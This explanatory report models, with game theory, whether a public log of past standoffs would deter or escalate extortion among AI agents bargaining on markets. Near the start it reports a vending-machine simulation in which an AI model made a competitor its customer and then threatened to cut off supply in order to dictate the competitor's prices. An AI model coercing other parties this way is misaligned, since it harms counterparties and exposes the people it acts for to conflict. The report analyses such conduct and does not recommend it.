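# Would shared records of past standoffs deter or escalate conflict among AI agents?

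## What would a shared record of standoffs change?

A shared record of standoffs is a log of past confrontations that agents other than the two parties can read. Readers can see which agents gave in to threats and which refused. Such a record is relevant to AI agents, programs that act for a person or company without step-by-step supervision, because they have begun to bargain with one another.

Suppose two AI agents buy parts for rival repair firms on the same online marketplace. One threatens to bid up the price of everything the other tries to buy this month unless it drops its bid for a batch of batteries. Carrying out the threat would cost the first firm money, because it would end up buying parts it does not want. The marketplace logs who threatened whom and who gave way, and every agent that later deals with either of them reads the entry before making an offer. Registries that list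 AI agents already exist, and this log would go further by recording how their standoffs ended.

The case is hypothetical, but its parts are plausible. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human stepped in once trading began. Anthropic did not design that market to be adversarial, but the testing company Andon Labs runs a harsher one, a simulation in which agents manage competing vending machines and only the most profitable will keep operating. In that simulation, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a competitor its wholesale customer, then tried to dictate the competitor's prices by threatening to cut off supply. A later model planned the same manoeuvre, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

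Here, a threat is a declared intention to harm another agent unless it meets a demand. Extortion is using a threat to get something the other agent would not otherwise give. The extorter makes the threat and the target receives it. The target can concede (or yield, used here as a synonym), or it can resist and risk the harm. A standoff is one such confrontation, which begins with the threat and ends in concession, withdrawal or harm. It escalates when neither side gives way and harm follows.

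Hard bargaining can look much like extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats the two as having the same payoff structure, since in both cases the parties haggle over a sum that leaves each better off than the worst outcome. They differ in what the extorter would do if it had no demand to make. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a threatened act as one that harms the target and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. In their example, Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob's agent refuses and she goes ahead, she wastes her money and Bob is worse off too. By contrast, a buyer who says it will shop elsewhere unless the price comes down would probably shop elsewhere anyway.

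### The extortion game

Alice's and Bob's choices depend on four quantities. The extorter gains *b* if the target yields, and loses *k* by carrying out the threat if the target resists. The target loses *d* by yielding and a larger amount, *h*, by resisting. The running example uses *b* = *k* = 1, *d* = 2 and *h* = 3.

| What happens | Extorter | Target | With the running numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
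| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Threat, target yields | +*b* | −*d* | +1 and −2 |
| Threat, target resists | −*k* | −*h* | −1 and −3 |

If the target resists with probability *q*, a threat brings the extorter (1 − *q*)*b* − *qk* on average, which is positive only when *q* is below *b*/(*b* + *k*). With the running numbers, this threshold is one half, so an extorter that thinks resistance is more likely than not does better to leave the target alone.

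That threshold does not include the target's losses, which matter to the extorter only through their effect on the target's choice. It depends heavily on *k*, what the extorter loses by carrying out the threat. If *k* falls from 1 to 0.1, the threshold rises to about 0.91, so the threat remains worthwhile unless the target is almost certain to resist. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents' growing skill at cyberattack, without matching defences, could make coercion easier and more widespread.

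A target that faces a believable threat once, with nobody watching, should yield, because losing 2 is better than losing 3. But the target has reason to doubt the threat, because once it has refused, the extorter gains nothing by giving up *k* to carry the threat out. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), by the RAND strategist Daniel Ellsberg, centres on this difficulty. Carrying out a threat is usually irrational or harmful to the extorter, so the extorter has to make the threat plausible, for instance by binding itself irrevocably or by staking something it would forfeit if it backed down. A research agenda on conflict between AI systems from the Effective Altruism Foundation makes the same point using game theory. If both sides are rational and meet only once, and each will do whatever is best for it at every later step, nobody carries out a threat and nobody should fear one.

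The same agenda gives reasons not to rely on that result. An extorter can make its threats credible by repeatedly carrying them out or by removing its own option to back down. People also routinely reject unfair splits of money, even when doing so leaves them with less, and AI systems might learn similar habits in training. The game above therefore assumes that the extorter is committed and carries out its threat whenever the target resists. In real standoffs, the extorter can also back down, even if that hurts its reputation.

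### Hawks, doves and the next dispute

In the extortion game one side threatens and the other answers. Often both could do either, as when two purchasing agents want the same batch and each could start a bidding war. Biologists model such contests with the hawk-dove game, which political scientists call chicken. Two players compete for a prize worth *v*. A hawk fights for it and a dove gives way to a hawk. In the version that Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, use, the payoffs run as follows:

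- A hawk that meets a dove takes *v*, and the dove gets nothing.
- Two doves each have an even chance of the prize without a fight, worth *v*/2 on average.
- Two hawks fight. Each wins *v* half the time and otherwise pays the cost of losing, *c*, so the average is (*v* − *c*)/2. Since *c* is greater than *v*, this is a loss.

A hawk does very well when nearly everyone else is a dove, but a dove does better when nearly everyone else is a hawk, because getting nothing beats an expected loss. The population settles where the two earn the same. With a share *p* of hawks, a hawk earns *p*(*v* − *c*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*v* and a dove earns (1 − *p*)*v*/2, so the two are equal when *p* = *v*/*c*. For a prize of 1 and a cost of 2, half the players are hawks and a quarter of all meetings are fights. The average player then earns 0.25, compared with 0.5 in a population of only doves.

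That calculation does not depend on what happened last time. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, argued that real commitments are interdependent in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. The United States had to react in one place, he argued, so that Soviet leaders would believe it would react in another. In his deliberately absurd example, the United States lets the Soviet Union have California and then fights for Texas. The Soviets could fairly complain of a broken promise, because giving up California had implied that Texas was available.

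Schelling saw that this linkage could trap a government as well as protect it. In his account, the United States had no real wish to take risks for Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast, but became committed to it once leaving under pressure would have looked like retreat. A country does not choose which of its disputes others will see as tests of its resolve.

An agent has a reputation for resolve when others believe it will accept losses rather than give way. Schelling was mainly concerned with a single observer, the Soviet leadership, which was also the opponent. Yuji Maeda's *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a survey published by the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, extends the logic to bystanders. If state X stands firm against Y, then Z, which had no part in the crisis, should also become less likely to challenge X. Scholars have disagreed about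 whether states reason this way, but Maeda judges that the prevailing view now favours some effect. Womack's *Contra Schelling* objects that coercion by a dominant power has become much less effective now that more actors matter and their disputes are entangled. A market full of AI agents is closer to the world Womack describes than to a contest between two superpowers, so the Cold War cases can show how a reputation for resolve could deter challenges, but not how strong the effect would be among AI agents.

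A shared record would make Z's part much easier. Its reach depends on visibility, which is the probability that a future opponent learns how an earlier standoff ended. Visibility is close to zero between strangers who have no log, and it rises towards one if everyone consults a shared log.

### Two predictions

The case for deterrence starts from the threshold. An extorter that reads the log can judge a target by its own history instead of treating it as average. If that history shows steady refusal, *q* is probably well above one half. The target might even be what game theorists call a committed type, an agent that always resists, whatever the consequences. The log also gives ordinary agents a reason to behave like one. Resisting today leaves the target 1 worse off than yielding, but every later threat it deters spares it a loss of 2. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a state that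 refuses to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives but build a reputation that saves more. Without a record, strangers never hear of the refusal, so it does not deter them.

The same arithmetic also supports the case for escalation. If a public concession draws even one more extorter, a target that yields both times loses 4, more than the 3 it would have lost by resisting at the start. So it resists a demand that it would have conceded in private. The extorter may also be reluctant to back down, since readers of the log would see that too. Maeda cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on how this happens between nuclear powers, where small issues become important because each side treats them as tests of resolve. The hawk-dove game gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and a visible win adds another half because later opponents will be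 more careful. If the loser of a fight still loses 2, the share of hawks rises from a half to three quarters, and fights go from a quarter of meetings to more than half.

That sum leaves out how readers use the information. Baker and colleagues study eavesdroppers, agents that choose how to act based on an opponent's last result against someone else. These eavesdroppers play dove against a recent winner and hawk against a recent loser. Playing dove against winners avoids fights, but playing hawk against losers can start them and also makes winning more valuable.

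The two camps agree that a record makes resistance more attractive, but they disagree about whether extorters will recognize a target's resolve before committing themselves. If they do, most of the damaging standoffs should never begin. If they threaten anyway, either because the target has no history yet or because they have their own reputation to protect, they face a target that now has too much to lose by settling.

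A shared log can also create extortion even if no target changes its conduct, because it helps extorters identify the targets that will yield. Suppose that 60 of 100 targets would resist and an extorter cannot tell which. The chance of resistance is 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the extorter threatens nobody. With the log, it can pick out the 40 that would yield and threaten only them.

### What to count

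"Deter or escalate" covers four outcomes that can move in different directions: threats made, threats conceded to, threats carried out, and total harm. Total harm is both parties' losses minus any gain to the extorter. A concession causes a total harm of *d* − *b*, which is 1 in the running example, and a threat carried out causes *h* + *k*, which is 4.

The figures below are invented to show how the four can move in different directions. They start from 100 targets, of which 10 would resist. In the second column, extorters use a log to avoid those 10, and nothing else changes. In the last two columns, targets resist more often because others will read the result, and 40 percent of those threatened resist. Extorters have cut back to 70 threats in one of these columns and 40 in the other.

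| | No log | Log, same conduct | Log, hardened targets, 70 threats | Log, hardened targets, 40 threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats made | 100 | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Threats conceded to | 90 | 90 | 42 | 24 |
| Threats carried out | 10 | 0 | 28 | 16 |
| Total harm | 130 | 90 | 154 | 88 |
| Harm per standoff | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

In the third column, the log reduces the number of threats by nearly a third, but the number carried out almost triples and total harm rises. Counting threats alone would therefore make the log look beneficial. Once targets have hardened this much, the log reduces total harm only if the number of threats falls below 60.

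Whether the record helps also depends on whose losses count. Targets lose 210 without a log and 168 in the third column, so they are better off with the record even though the two sides together are worse off. The extorters' net gain falls from 80 to 14, mostly because fewer targets concede and partly because the extorters carry out more threats. A marketplace operator may not mind that very much, but it would mind harm to agents that had no part in the standoff, and the game leaves out such harm.

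## How can a public record make extortion unprofitable, and how public must it be?

A log deters extortion only if its readers expect a target to act as it did before. In the simplest model of the problem, they have no reason to. The economist Reinhard Selten described this difficulty in 1978 using the example of a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town, a local firm decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that hurts both. The local firms decide one after another, and each knows how the chain treated the earlier ones. Under the usual assumptions about rationality, the chain never starts a price war, even though fighting the first rival should seemingly deter the rest.

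Here, the chain store is the target and the local firms are the extorters. Economists used the story to study when a monopolist would ruin newcomers to protect itself, so in their version the newcomers are the sympathetic side. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so whatever lets a target scare off extorters could also let it scare off honest competitors.

### Why rational extorters would ignore the log

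Suppose 100 extorters approach the same target one after another, with the same payoffs as in the running example. Each reads the full log before approaching, and everyone knows that the hundredth is the last.

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last threat. No one remains to read the result of that encounter, so the target takes the smaller loss and yields. The last extorter knows this and threatens. Refusing the 99th extorter would not deter the 100th, which will threaten whatever happens, so the target yields to the 99th too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier extorter, back to the first. All 100 threaten and the target loses 200, just as it would without a log.

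Selten himself found this implausible and called it a paradox. In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out that even if the target had refused every extorter so far, the next one should still expect a concession, because past refusals give it no reason to doubt that the target will yield. They trace this result to common knowledge: everyone knows that yielding is the target's best reply, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

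One way to make deterrence possible is to have no known last extorter. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the supply of extorters never runs out, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone) in which the target would refuse every threat and so receives none. But the same game has many other equilibria, so deterrence is not guaranteed.

### A one percent doubt

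Kreps and Wilson (1982) offer a better repair in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. They keep the fixed number of rounds but make the extorters slightly unsure whether the target prefers fighting to conceding. Milgrom and Roberts reach much the same result by supposing that the target might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. In both versions, there is a small chance that the target is a committed type.

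In this example, 1 percent of targets are committed and never concede. The other 99 percent are ordinary, with the payoffs above. A single concession therefore proves that a target is ordinary. Selten's argument then applies, so every remaining extorter threatens and the target yields each time. An ordinary target that concedes to the first extorter saves 1 that day and loses 2 to each of the next 99. It does much better to refuse and leave readers of the record unsure which kind of target it is. The extorters can work this out too, so the early ones expect either kind of target to refuse and stay away.

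The effect has to weaken towards the end, when an ordinary target has little future left to protect. A short argument shows how late this happens. An extorter makes a threat only if it thinks the chance of resistance is one half or less. If the target then resists, the probability that it is committed at least doubles under Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given new evidence), because a committed target was certain to resist. Starting from 1 percent, that probability rises to at least 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 percent. After six refusals it is above one half, so no further threat is worth making, however long the line of extorters.

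Kreps and Wilson give the exact rule. An extorter stays away if the probability that the target is committed exceeds *tⁿ*, where *t* is the extorter's threshold (one half in the running example) and *n* is the number of extorters left, including this one. If that probability is 1 percent, nobody threatens while seven or more extorters remain, because one half to the seventh power is 0.78 percent and to the sixth is 1.56 percent.

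When eight or more extorters remain, counting the current one, even an ordinary target would certainly resist. When seven remain, the current extorter would meet resistance with probability 0.64, which is still enough to deter it. When six remain, the probability drops to 0.32 and the extorter makes its threat. The first 94 of the 100 extorters therefore never make a threat.

An ordinary target can now expect to lose 12 in all, as much as if it yielded to the last six extorters. With no record, each extorter would know only that 99 targets in 100 give way, so all 100 would threaten and the target would lose 200. Total harm also falls, from 100 with 100 private concessions to at most 24 with six standoffs, even if every threat is carried out.

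The starting doubt can be very small. Kreps and Wilson point out that, with the same threshold of one half, a chance of one in a thousand is enough when more than ten rounds remain. Milgrom and Roberts find that as the doubt approaches zero, a fight would still deter later entrants somewhat, but the probability of a fight also approaches zero.

This favours the deterrence camp about as strongly as any model could. It depends on several conditions, though, and some are easier to meet than others:

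- **Refusing must not cost too much.** A refusal costs the target *h* − *d* more than a concession, and scaring off one later extorter saves it *d*. The simple result above needs the first amount to be smaller than the second, so *h* must be below 2*d*. Here 3 is below 4. If resisting cost 5, each refusal would have to scare off at least two extorters to pay for itself. Kreps and Wilson find that deterrence still holds then, provided enough rounds remain, but play near the end gets more complicated.
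- **Carrying out threats must cost the extorter something.** With *k* at 0.1 instead of 1, each refusal moves readers' beliefs much less, and threats stop only while 49 or more extorters remain. The ordinary target's expected loss goes from 12 to 96.
- **The target must care about the future.** In the running example, if it gives each standoff less than a third of the weight of the one before, it yields to the first threat, because even frightening off every later extorter would not repay the refusal. An agent whose operator expects to replace it next week may be in that position.

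The model gives the same result whether the target meets 100 strangers or one extorter 100 times. A returning extorter would remember every refusal without a log, and the log gives strangers the same information.

The readers also have to agree on what a refusal means. Kreps and Wilson found an equilibrium with two extorters in which the second takes a refusal as a sign of weakness and a concession as consistent with strength, so even a committed target gives in to the first extorter. They rule this out by assuming that readers never see a target as weaker for refusing, which seems reasonable.

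### When extorters can learn about the target some other way

In the discussion so far, extorters learn about the target only from its conduct. They could also learn about an AI agent's character in other ways, such as by testing the same underlying model in private or getting hold of the agent's instructions.

Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that a target's reputation can survive even when every extorter knows that the target is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The target may still fight to impress the others, so each extorter risks a fight.

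Public news about the target is a bigger problem. Dilmé and Kolb (2025), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, add to the 1982 models a noisy signal about the target's type that everyone sees at the end of each round. A longer future makes a reputation more valuable, but it also gives the signals more time to reveal the target's type. Which effect is stronger depends on how much more the target loses by refusing than by conceding. If the difference is below a certain threshold, even the slightest initial doubt about the target's type protects it, provided the line of extorters is long enough. Above that threshold, an extorter that starts with a low enough opinion of the target will threaten it immediately, however many others are waiting.

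The news wears away an ordinary target's reputation in a finite time on average, so a refusal deters extorters only for a limited period, however patient the target is. As the news gets close to revealing everything, the outcome approaches that of a single meeting, where an extorter stays away only if it already puts the probability that the target is committed above one half, the same threshold as before. In a marketplace, a log of refusals would therefore help most when outsiders cannot easily learn agents' dispositions in other ways.

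### How many opponents need to see it?

The results above also assume that every extorter reads the whole log. Khachatryan and Lukyanov (2025) drop that assumption in *Reputational Deterrence and the Scope of Entry*. In the first version of their model, an incumbent deals with one challenger, and a second challenger may then learn the outcome, depending on how visible it is.

In the extortion case, a target that refuses in the first standoff loses *h* − *d* more than if it had yielded. It can gain at most *d* from refusing, and only if the second extorter learns of the refusal and stays away. So refusing for the sake of reputation is worthwhile only if visibility exceeds (*h* − *d*)/*d*, which is one half in the running example. Below that, an ordinary target yields to the first extorter even though there is a log.

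It does not follow in general from Khachatryan and Lukyanov's formulas that later challenges become more likely as visibility rises, although they state this as a general result. If it were true, it would be a strong reason against shared records.

Suppose first that one target in five is committed. An extorter with no information threatens because four in five targets will yield, so with no visibility the second extorter always threatens. At a visibility of 0.4, ordinary targets still yield to the first extorter, but the second avoids a committed target whenever it learns of the refusal. That happens with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the chance of a second threat falls to 0.92.

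When visibility is above one half, some ordinary targets begin to copy committed ones. If they all did, a refusal would carry no information and deter nobody. In equilibrium, a quarter of ordinary targets refuse. After seeing a refusal, the second extorter faces even odds that the target is committed, and it stays away just often enough to make refusing worthwhile. The chance of a second threat is then 0.8 at any visibility above one half. This figure assumes that an extorter threatens only some of the time when it is indifferent between threatening and staying away, whereas Khachatryan and Lukyanov assume that it always threatens.

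For this case, the table shows the total harm per target across both standoffs, counting a concession as 1 unit and a threat carried out as 4.

| One target in five committed | No visibility | Visibility 0.4 | Visibility above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a second threat | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Threats made, both standoffs | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| Threats conceded to | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
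| Threats carried out | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Total harm | 3.20 | 2.88 | 3.30 |

The last column has the fewest threats and the most harm. At low visibility, the log only steers extorters away from targets that would never have yielded, which is good for everyone. At high visibility, some ordinary targets refuse the first extorter to look committed, and those refusals cause more harm than the drop in threats prevents. Ordinary targets don't benefit either, because they expect to lose 4 over the two standoffs whether they refuse or yield, the same as with no log.

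Now suppose that three targets in five are committed. An extorter with no information stays away, so normally nobody makes a first threat. If somebody does, an ordinary target yields when visibility is low, and the log can only do harm, because it may expose the concession. The chance of a second threat is 0.4 times the visibility, so it rises from zero towards 0.2 as visibility approaches one half. Above one half, ordinary targets refuse the first threat too, and the chance of a second drops to zero.

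The claim that later challenges rise with visibility therefore holds in the second case, up to a visibility of one half, and fails in the first. The proof treats the target's conduct as fixed, which leaves out the jump at one half. Even with conduct fixed, it doesn't account for a visible refusal deterring an extorter that would otherwise have threatened. A later version of the paper concludes instead that visibility can raise or lower entry overall, and that in one benchmark case the overall effect is exactly zero.

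The threshold of one half is also a worst case, because it applies when only one more extorter will come along. In the first version of the paper, the incentive to refuse grows in proportion to the number of opponents still to come. Suppose ten more extorters will come, and each has the same chance of learning about a refusal and stays away if it does. Refusing then breaks even when that chance is one twentieth, rather than one half. Even a log that few agents read could therefore change how targets behave in a market with many extorters.

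Khachatryan and Lukyanov find that errors of either kind in the log make a recorded refusal a weaker deterrent. The loss can be large. If one target in five is committed to refusing, ordinary targets always yield, and one entry in five records the wrong outcome, then a target with a logged refusal has only a 50% chance of being committed, and an extorter that reads the entry loses nothing by threatening anyway.

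In the later version of the paper, the second challenger chooses how many markets to enter, and the incumbent, which can defend only so much at once, has to spread its response across all of them. As visibility rises and more weak incumbents fight to look strong, a challenger that has seen one fight tends to enter more markets. An agent with a fixed budget for withstanding threats would have the same weakness, because a record of it refusing one demand is little evidence that it could refuse five at once.

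### When looking up a target costs something

When records are highly visible, ordinary targets copy committed ones by refusing, and this can remove an extorter's reason to read the record. Suppose the second extorter in the case above can choose whether to look up the target's record. If ordinary targets always yield, looking is worth 0.2 to the extorter, because it avoids losing 1 to the one target in five that is committed. Once a quarter of ordinary targets refuse, looking is worth nothing, because threatening a target that has refused before breaks even and the extorter does as well by threatening everyone. If reading the record then takes any effort, even a little computing time, a self-interested extorter will not read it, and if extorters stop reading, ordinary targets have no reason to refuse.

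*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models this problem in a large population. Challengers meet defenders at random and can try to take a defender's property or leave it alone. If a challenger tries to take it, the defender yields or fights, and a fight harms both sides. Challengers can always take, always refrain, or accept a small loss to check the defender's reputation and take only from the weak. Defenders choose how often to fight. Individuals switch to whichever strategy currently does best.

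If checking defenders takes any effort, deterrence is never evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, which requires that a population resist any small group of newcomers with a different strategy. When all defenders fight, checking them is wasted effort, so challengers stop checking. When all challengers leave property alone, defenders never have to fight, so those unwilling to fight do just as well as the rest and can become more common by chance. Eventually there are enough of them to make taking property worthwhile again.

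In practice, a population can still settle into lasting deterrence, depending on how much challengers learn when they check a defender's record. Suppose they see only the defender's last response to a taking. Defenders who sometimes fight and sometimes yield then do worse than those who always do one or the other, so the population splits into fighters and yielders. This split makes checking worthwhile, and checking rewards fighting. A reputation for toughness also lasts, because challengers who check leave the defender alone, so it has no chance to yield and spoil its record. Once most defenders are ready to fight, most challengers refrain without checking. In one simulation with 10,000 agents, about 70 percent of challengers ended up refraining unconditionally and about 20 percent kept checking.

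Deterrence broke down when challengers could see a long history. A challenger who can estimate how often a defender fights will take from those below the break-even rate and leave the rest alone. That rate is the same threshold as before, one half in the running example. Defenders have no reason to fight more often than that, so they cluster at the threshold. Once they are all alike, challengers learn nothing useful by checking and stop doing it. Defenders who yield then spread again, followed by challengers who take unconditionally. In a simulation where challengers could see 35 past actions, with the costs unchanged, the population ended with challengers taking and defenders yielding. When Berger and De Silva varied the length of the history, defenders' average payoff fell steadily as the history grew and then collapsed at a critical length.

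This seems to contradict the 1982 models, in which deterrence works very well. But in those models extorters see everything without having to look it up, and there is always some chance that the target is committed and will never reduce its refusals to the minimum needed for deterrence. Berger and De Silva's simulated agents try random strategies only about once in a thousand rounds, which was too rare to keep checking worthwhile. Their result therefore looks most worrying for a market in which every agent adjusts its conduct to the log. If some operators deployed agents that always refuse, whatever the log rewards, looking targets up would remain worthwhile. Showing each agent the relevant entries automatically would also help, although if many targets refused only that minimum amount, readers would still have little reason to act on what they saw.

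### Yielding some of the time

Defenders in that model drift towards the threshold out of self-interest, but some people have proposed moving to it deliberately. Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the idea from *planecrash*, a work of fiction co-written by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay starts with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing if they reject it.

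Suppose two agents are dividing 12 coins and an even split is fair. If the proposer offers 5 and keeps 7, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 coins, which is less than a fair offer would bring. If it tries to keep 8, the responder accepts with a probability somewhat further below 6/8, so the proposer expects even less. Always refusing unfair offers would also discourage them, but both sides would lose all 12 coins whenever they honestly disagreed about what was fair. Accepting as often as possible without rewarding unfair offers wastes much less.

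The same reasoning applies to threats, since an extorter has nothing to gain from a target that refuses slightly more often than the threshold. In the running example, the target could refuse 51 percent of threats, and an extorter would expect to lose 0.02 per attempt. Compared with always refusing, this would also reduce the damage from threats made by mistake or by extorters that cannot learn. A target that always refuses loses 3 per threat, and total harm is 4. A target that refuses about half the time loses 2.5 on average, and total harm also averages 2.5. The saving nearly disappears if the extorter loses little by carrying out a threat, because the target then has to refuse almost every threat. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the extorter's payoffs to refuse outright.

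But an outsider cannot check a probability from one outcome. Once the threat arrives, the target would rather lose 2 than 3, and it can always yield and claim that the dice came up that way. In the fiction, people throw the dice in public. A commenter on the essay suggests that open statistics on how an agent has acted in similar situations could serve the same purpose, and a shared log could supply them.

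Readers would then have to judge the rate of refusals and give little weight to any single entry. The reader in Kreps and Wilson's model instead takes one concession as proof that the target will always yield. If a target refused 51 percent of threats, such a reader would start threatening it after the first concession and keep doing so. This extorter would nearly break even, so it would learn very little from its losses, while the target would lose an average of 2.5 per threat. The extorter would learn faster if the target refused somewhat more often than the minimum. At 60 percent, the extorter loses 0.2 per attempt and the target's average loss rises only to 2.6.

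A target's refusal rate is hard to judge from a short record, however. After ten standoffs, a target that refuses 60 percent of threats will show fewer than five refusals about one time in six, while a target that refuses only 30 percent will show five or more about one time in seven. Telling 50 percent from 40 percent with reasonable confidence takes about 100 entries, and a target that deters well will never collect that many, because extorters leave it alone. The entries also have to be comparable, because the right rate of refusal depends on what the extorter stood to gain and lose. A raw count that mixes threats with different stakes could make a careful target look weak, or the reverse.

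Once a target has 100 entries on file, one more concession lowers its refusal rate by about a percentage point and immediately saves it 1, so each target has reason to let its rate fall to just above the threshold. Berger and De Silva's defenders gather there, and at that point looking anyone up is no longer worth the fee. Probabilistic yielding therefore needs the detailed, rate-based record that did worst in their simulations. The proposal could still work if reading the record is free or if targets are bound by design to their stated rate, but a log alone would not keep them to it.

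Extorters can also get around the policy by making another offer. In a version with 10 coins, the responder might decide to consider only fair offers once it has rejected an unfair one. Another commenter shows that the proposer can exploit this by first trying to keep 9, which succeeds about half the time, and offering an even split if that fails. The proposer then averages 7 coins and the responder 3.

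An extorter that can withdraw a refused threat at no cost has the same advantage. Its *k* is effectively zero, so the threshold rises to one and any chance of a concession makes the threat worth trying. Samin's answer is to reject every early offer and apply the probabilities only to the final one, but this requires knowing which offer is final.

A more basic objection in the same discussion is that the extorter might commit first. The target gains by fixing a policy that ignores the extorter's, so that extorters learn to leave it alone, but an extorter gains in the same way by committing to threaten whatever the target's policy is, so that targets learn to give in. The proposal doesn't explain why the target's commitment should prevail.

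## What happens when the extorter has a reputation to protect too?

So far, this report has assumed uncertainty about the target but not the extorter. A real log would show how both have behaved. If Alice threatens Bob's firm and drops the matter when he refuses, her next target can see that she backed down and will be less inclined to pay. Alice may therefore carry out a threat that has already failed, to avoid a record of backing down.

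Kreps and Wilson study this situation in the second model of their 1982 paper. One extorter and one target meet many times, and either may be a committed type. A committed extorter makes the threat in every round and carries it out whenever the target resists. Each agent knows its own type but not the other's.

As in the one-sided model, a target that concedes once faces a threat in every remaining round. The extorter can now also reveal that it is ordinary, which it does if it skips a round. It then makes no threats until almost the end. Until one side gives way, the extorter keeps carrying out its threat and both keep losing. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which the side that holds out longer wins.

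### How often each side gives way

Kreps and Wilson found the round-by-round version extremely tedious to solve, so they solved one with very short rounds and correspondingly small stakes. The figures below come from that version, so they are approximate for a contest with distinct rounds.

In equilibrium, an ordinary agent has to be indifferent between fighting one more round and giving way now. If it preferred to fight on, it would never give way, and an ordinary opponent would do better to quit immediately. If it preferred to quit, it would have done so already. Indifference means that the cost of another round equals the chance that the opponent gives way in that round, multiplied by what the agent would then gain. Rearranged, this gives the rule for both sides:

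*chance that one side gives way in a round = its opponent's cost of another round ÷ its opponent's gain if it gives way*

Suppose *t* rounds remain. The extorter loses *k* by fighting another round and would gain *b* in every remaining round if the target conceded, so the target gives way with probability *k*/(*bt*). The target loses *h* − *d* more by holding out than by conceding, and avoids losing *d* in every remaining round if the extorter stops. The extorter therefore gives way with probability (*h* − *d*)/(*dt*). With the numbers from the running example and 50 rounds left, the target gives way with probability 2 percent and the extorter with probability 1 percent. With ten rounds left, the probabilities are 10 and 5 percent.

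How often an agent gives way depends on its opponent's stakes, not its own. Relative to what it loses in each round, the target has more to gain from winning than the extorter does, so even a small chance that the extorter will give way is enough to keep the target fighting.

### Why the weaker reputation gives way first

Each round of fighting makes both agents look more committed. The target's reputation grows faster, because an uncommitted target would have been more likely than an uncommitted extorter to give way by then.

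Both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. If the target's reputation got there first, an ordinary extorter would know that it could not win and would quit. An ordinary target would foresee this and so would not have conceded shortly before. With the numbers in the running example, the two reach certainty together only if the extorter's initial chance of being committed is the square root of the target's. If one target in 100 is committed, one extorter in ten must be. The extorter's chance must start higher because its reputation grows more slowly.

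If the extorter starts below the balance point, an ordinary extorter sometimes gives up before the first round, just often enough that one in ten of the extorters who remain is committed. If the extorter starts above the balance point, ordinary targets sometimes concede at the start in the same way. The weaker side is therefore the one whose reputation is low relative to the stakes, which is not always the side less likely to be committed.

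The table shows what happens over 100 rounds when one target in 100 is committed. The losses and gains are those of ordinary agents.

| Chance that the extorter is committed | Who gives way at once | Expected rounds of fighting | Target's loss | Extorter's gain | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Extorter, 90% of the time | 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5% | Extorter, 50% | 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
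| 10% | Neither | 40 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 20% | Target, 75% | 10 | 200 | 75 | 125 |
| 50% | Target, 96% | 2 | 200 | 96 | 104 |

At the balance point, the fight lasts 40 rounds on average, and one in ten lasts more than 78. The target gives way first in about two-thirds of fights. Total harm is 200, twice what it would be if the target conceded in all 100 rounds. An ordinary target expects to lose as much as if it had never resisted, and an ordinary extorter expects to gain nothing, because the losses from fighting cancel out anything either could have won.

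But when both agents have a 1 percent chance of being committed, total harm is only 20. So a second reputation turns deterrence into a long fight when the two reputations are closely matched, given the stakes, but not necessarily otherwise.

The result depends heavily on how much the extorter loses by carrying out its threat. If *k* falls from 1 to 0.1, the balance point drops from one extorter in ten to one in ten billion. When both agents have a 1 percent chance of being committed, the extorter gives up 90 percent of the time if *k* is 1, but the target concedes immediately about 97 percent of the time if *k* is 0.1. Extorters would therefore have the advantage when they lose little by carrying out their threats, even in a market where everyone can see who has backed down.

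Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result from this kind of analysis by choosing the initial doubts cleverly, and they saw nothing in game theory that would help with the choice. Here the only doubt is whether an agent is committed to fighting. Readers of a real log might also wonder whether an agent had been badly configured or had misread a message, and they would then learn less from a refusal.

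### How a log gives the extorter a stake

A long fight also requires both sides to have a reputation they can use later. Kreps and Wilson consider a target that faces a series of extorters, all of the same type, each of which plays only once. If the first extorter is ordinary, it nearly always stays away, since it gains nothing from looking committed. The target may still fight the first few threats to discourage ordinary extorters from making them, but no single extorter fights hard to build a reputation.

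Without a shared log, an extorter that moves from stranger to stranger can drop a threat that fails, and its next target won't know. A log lets later targets see that it backed down, which gives it a reason to keep fighting even a target it will never meet again.

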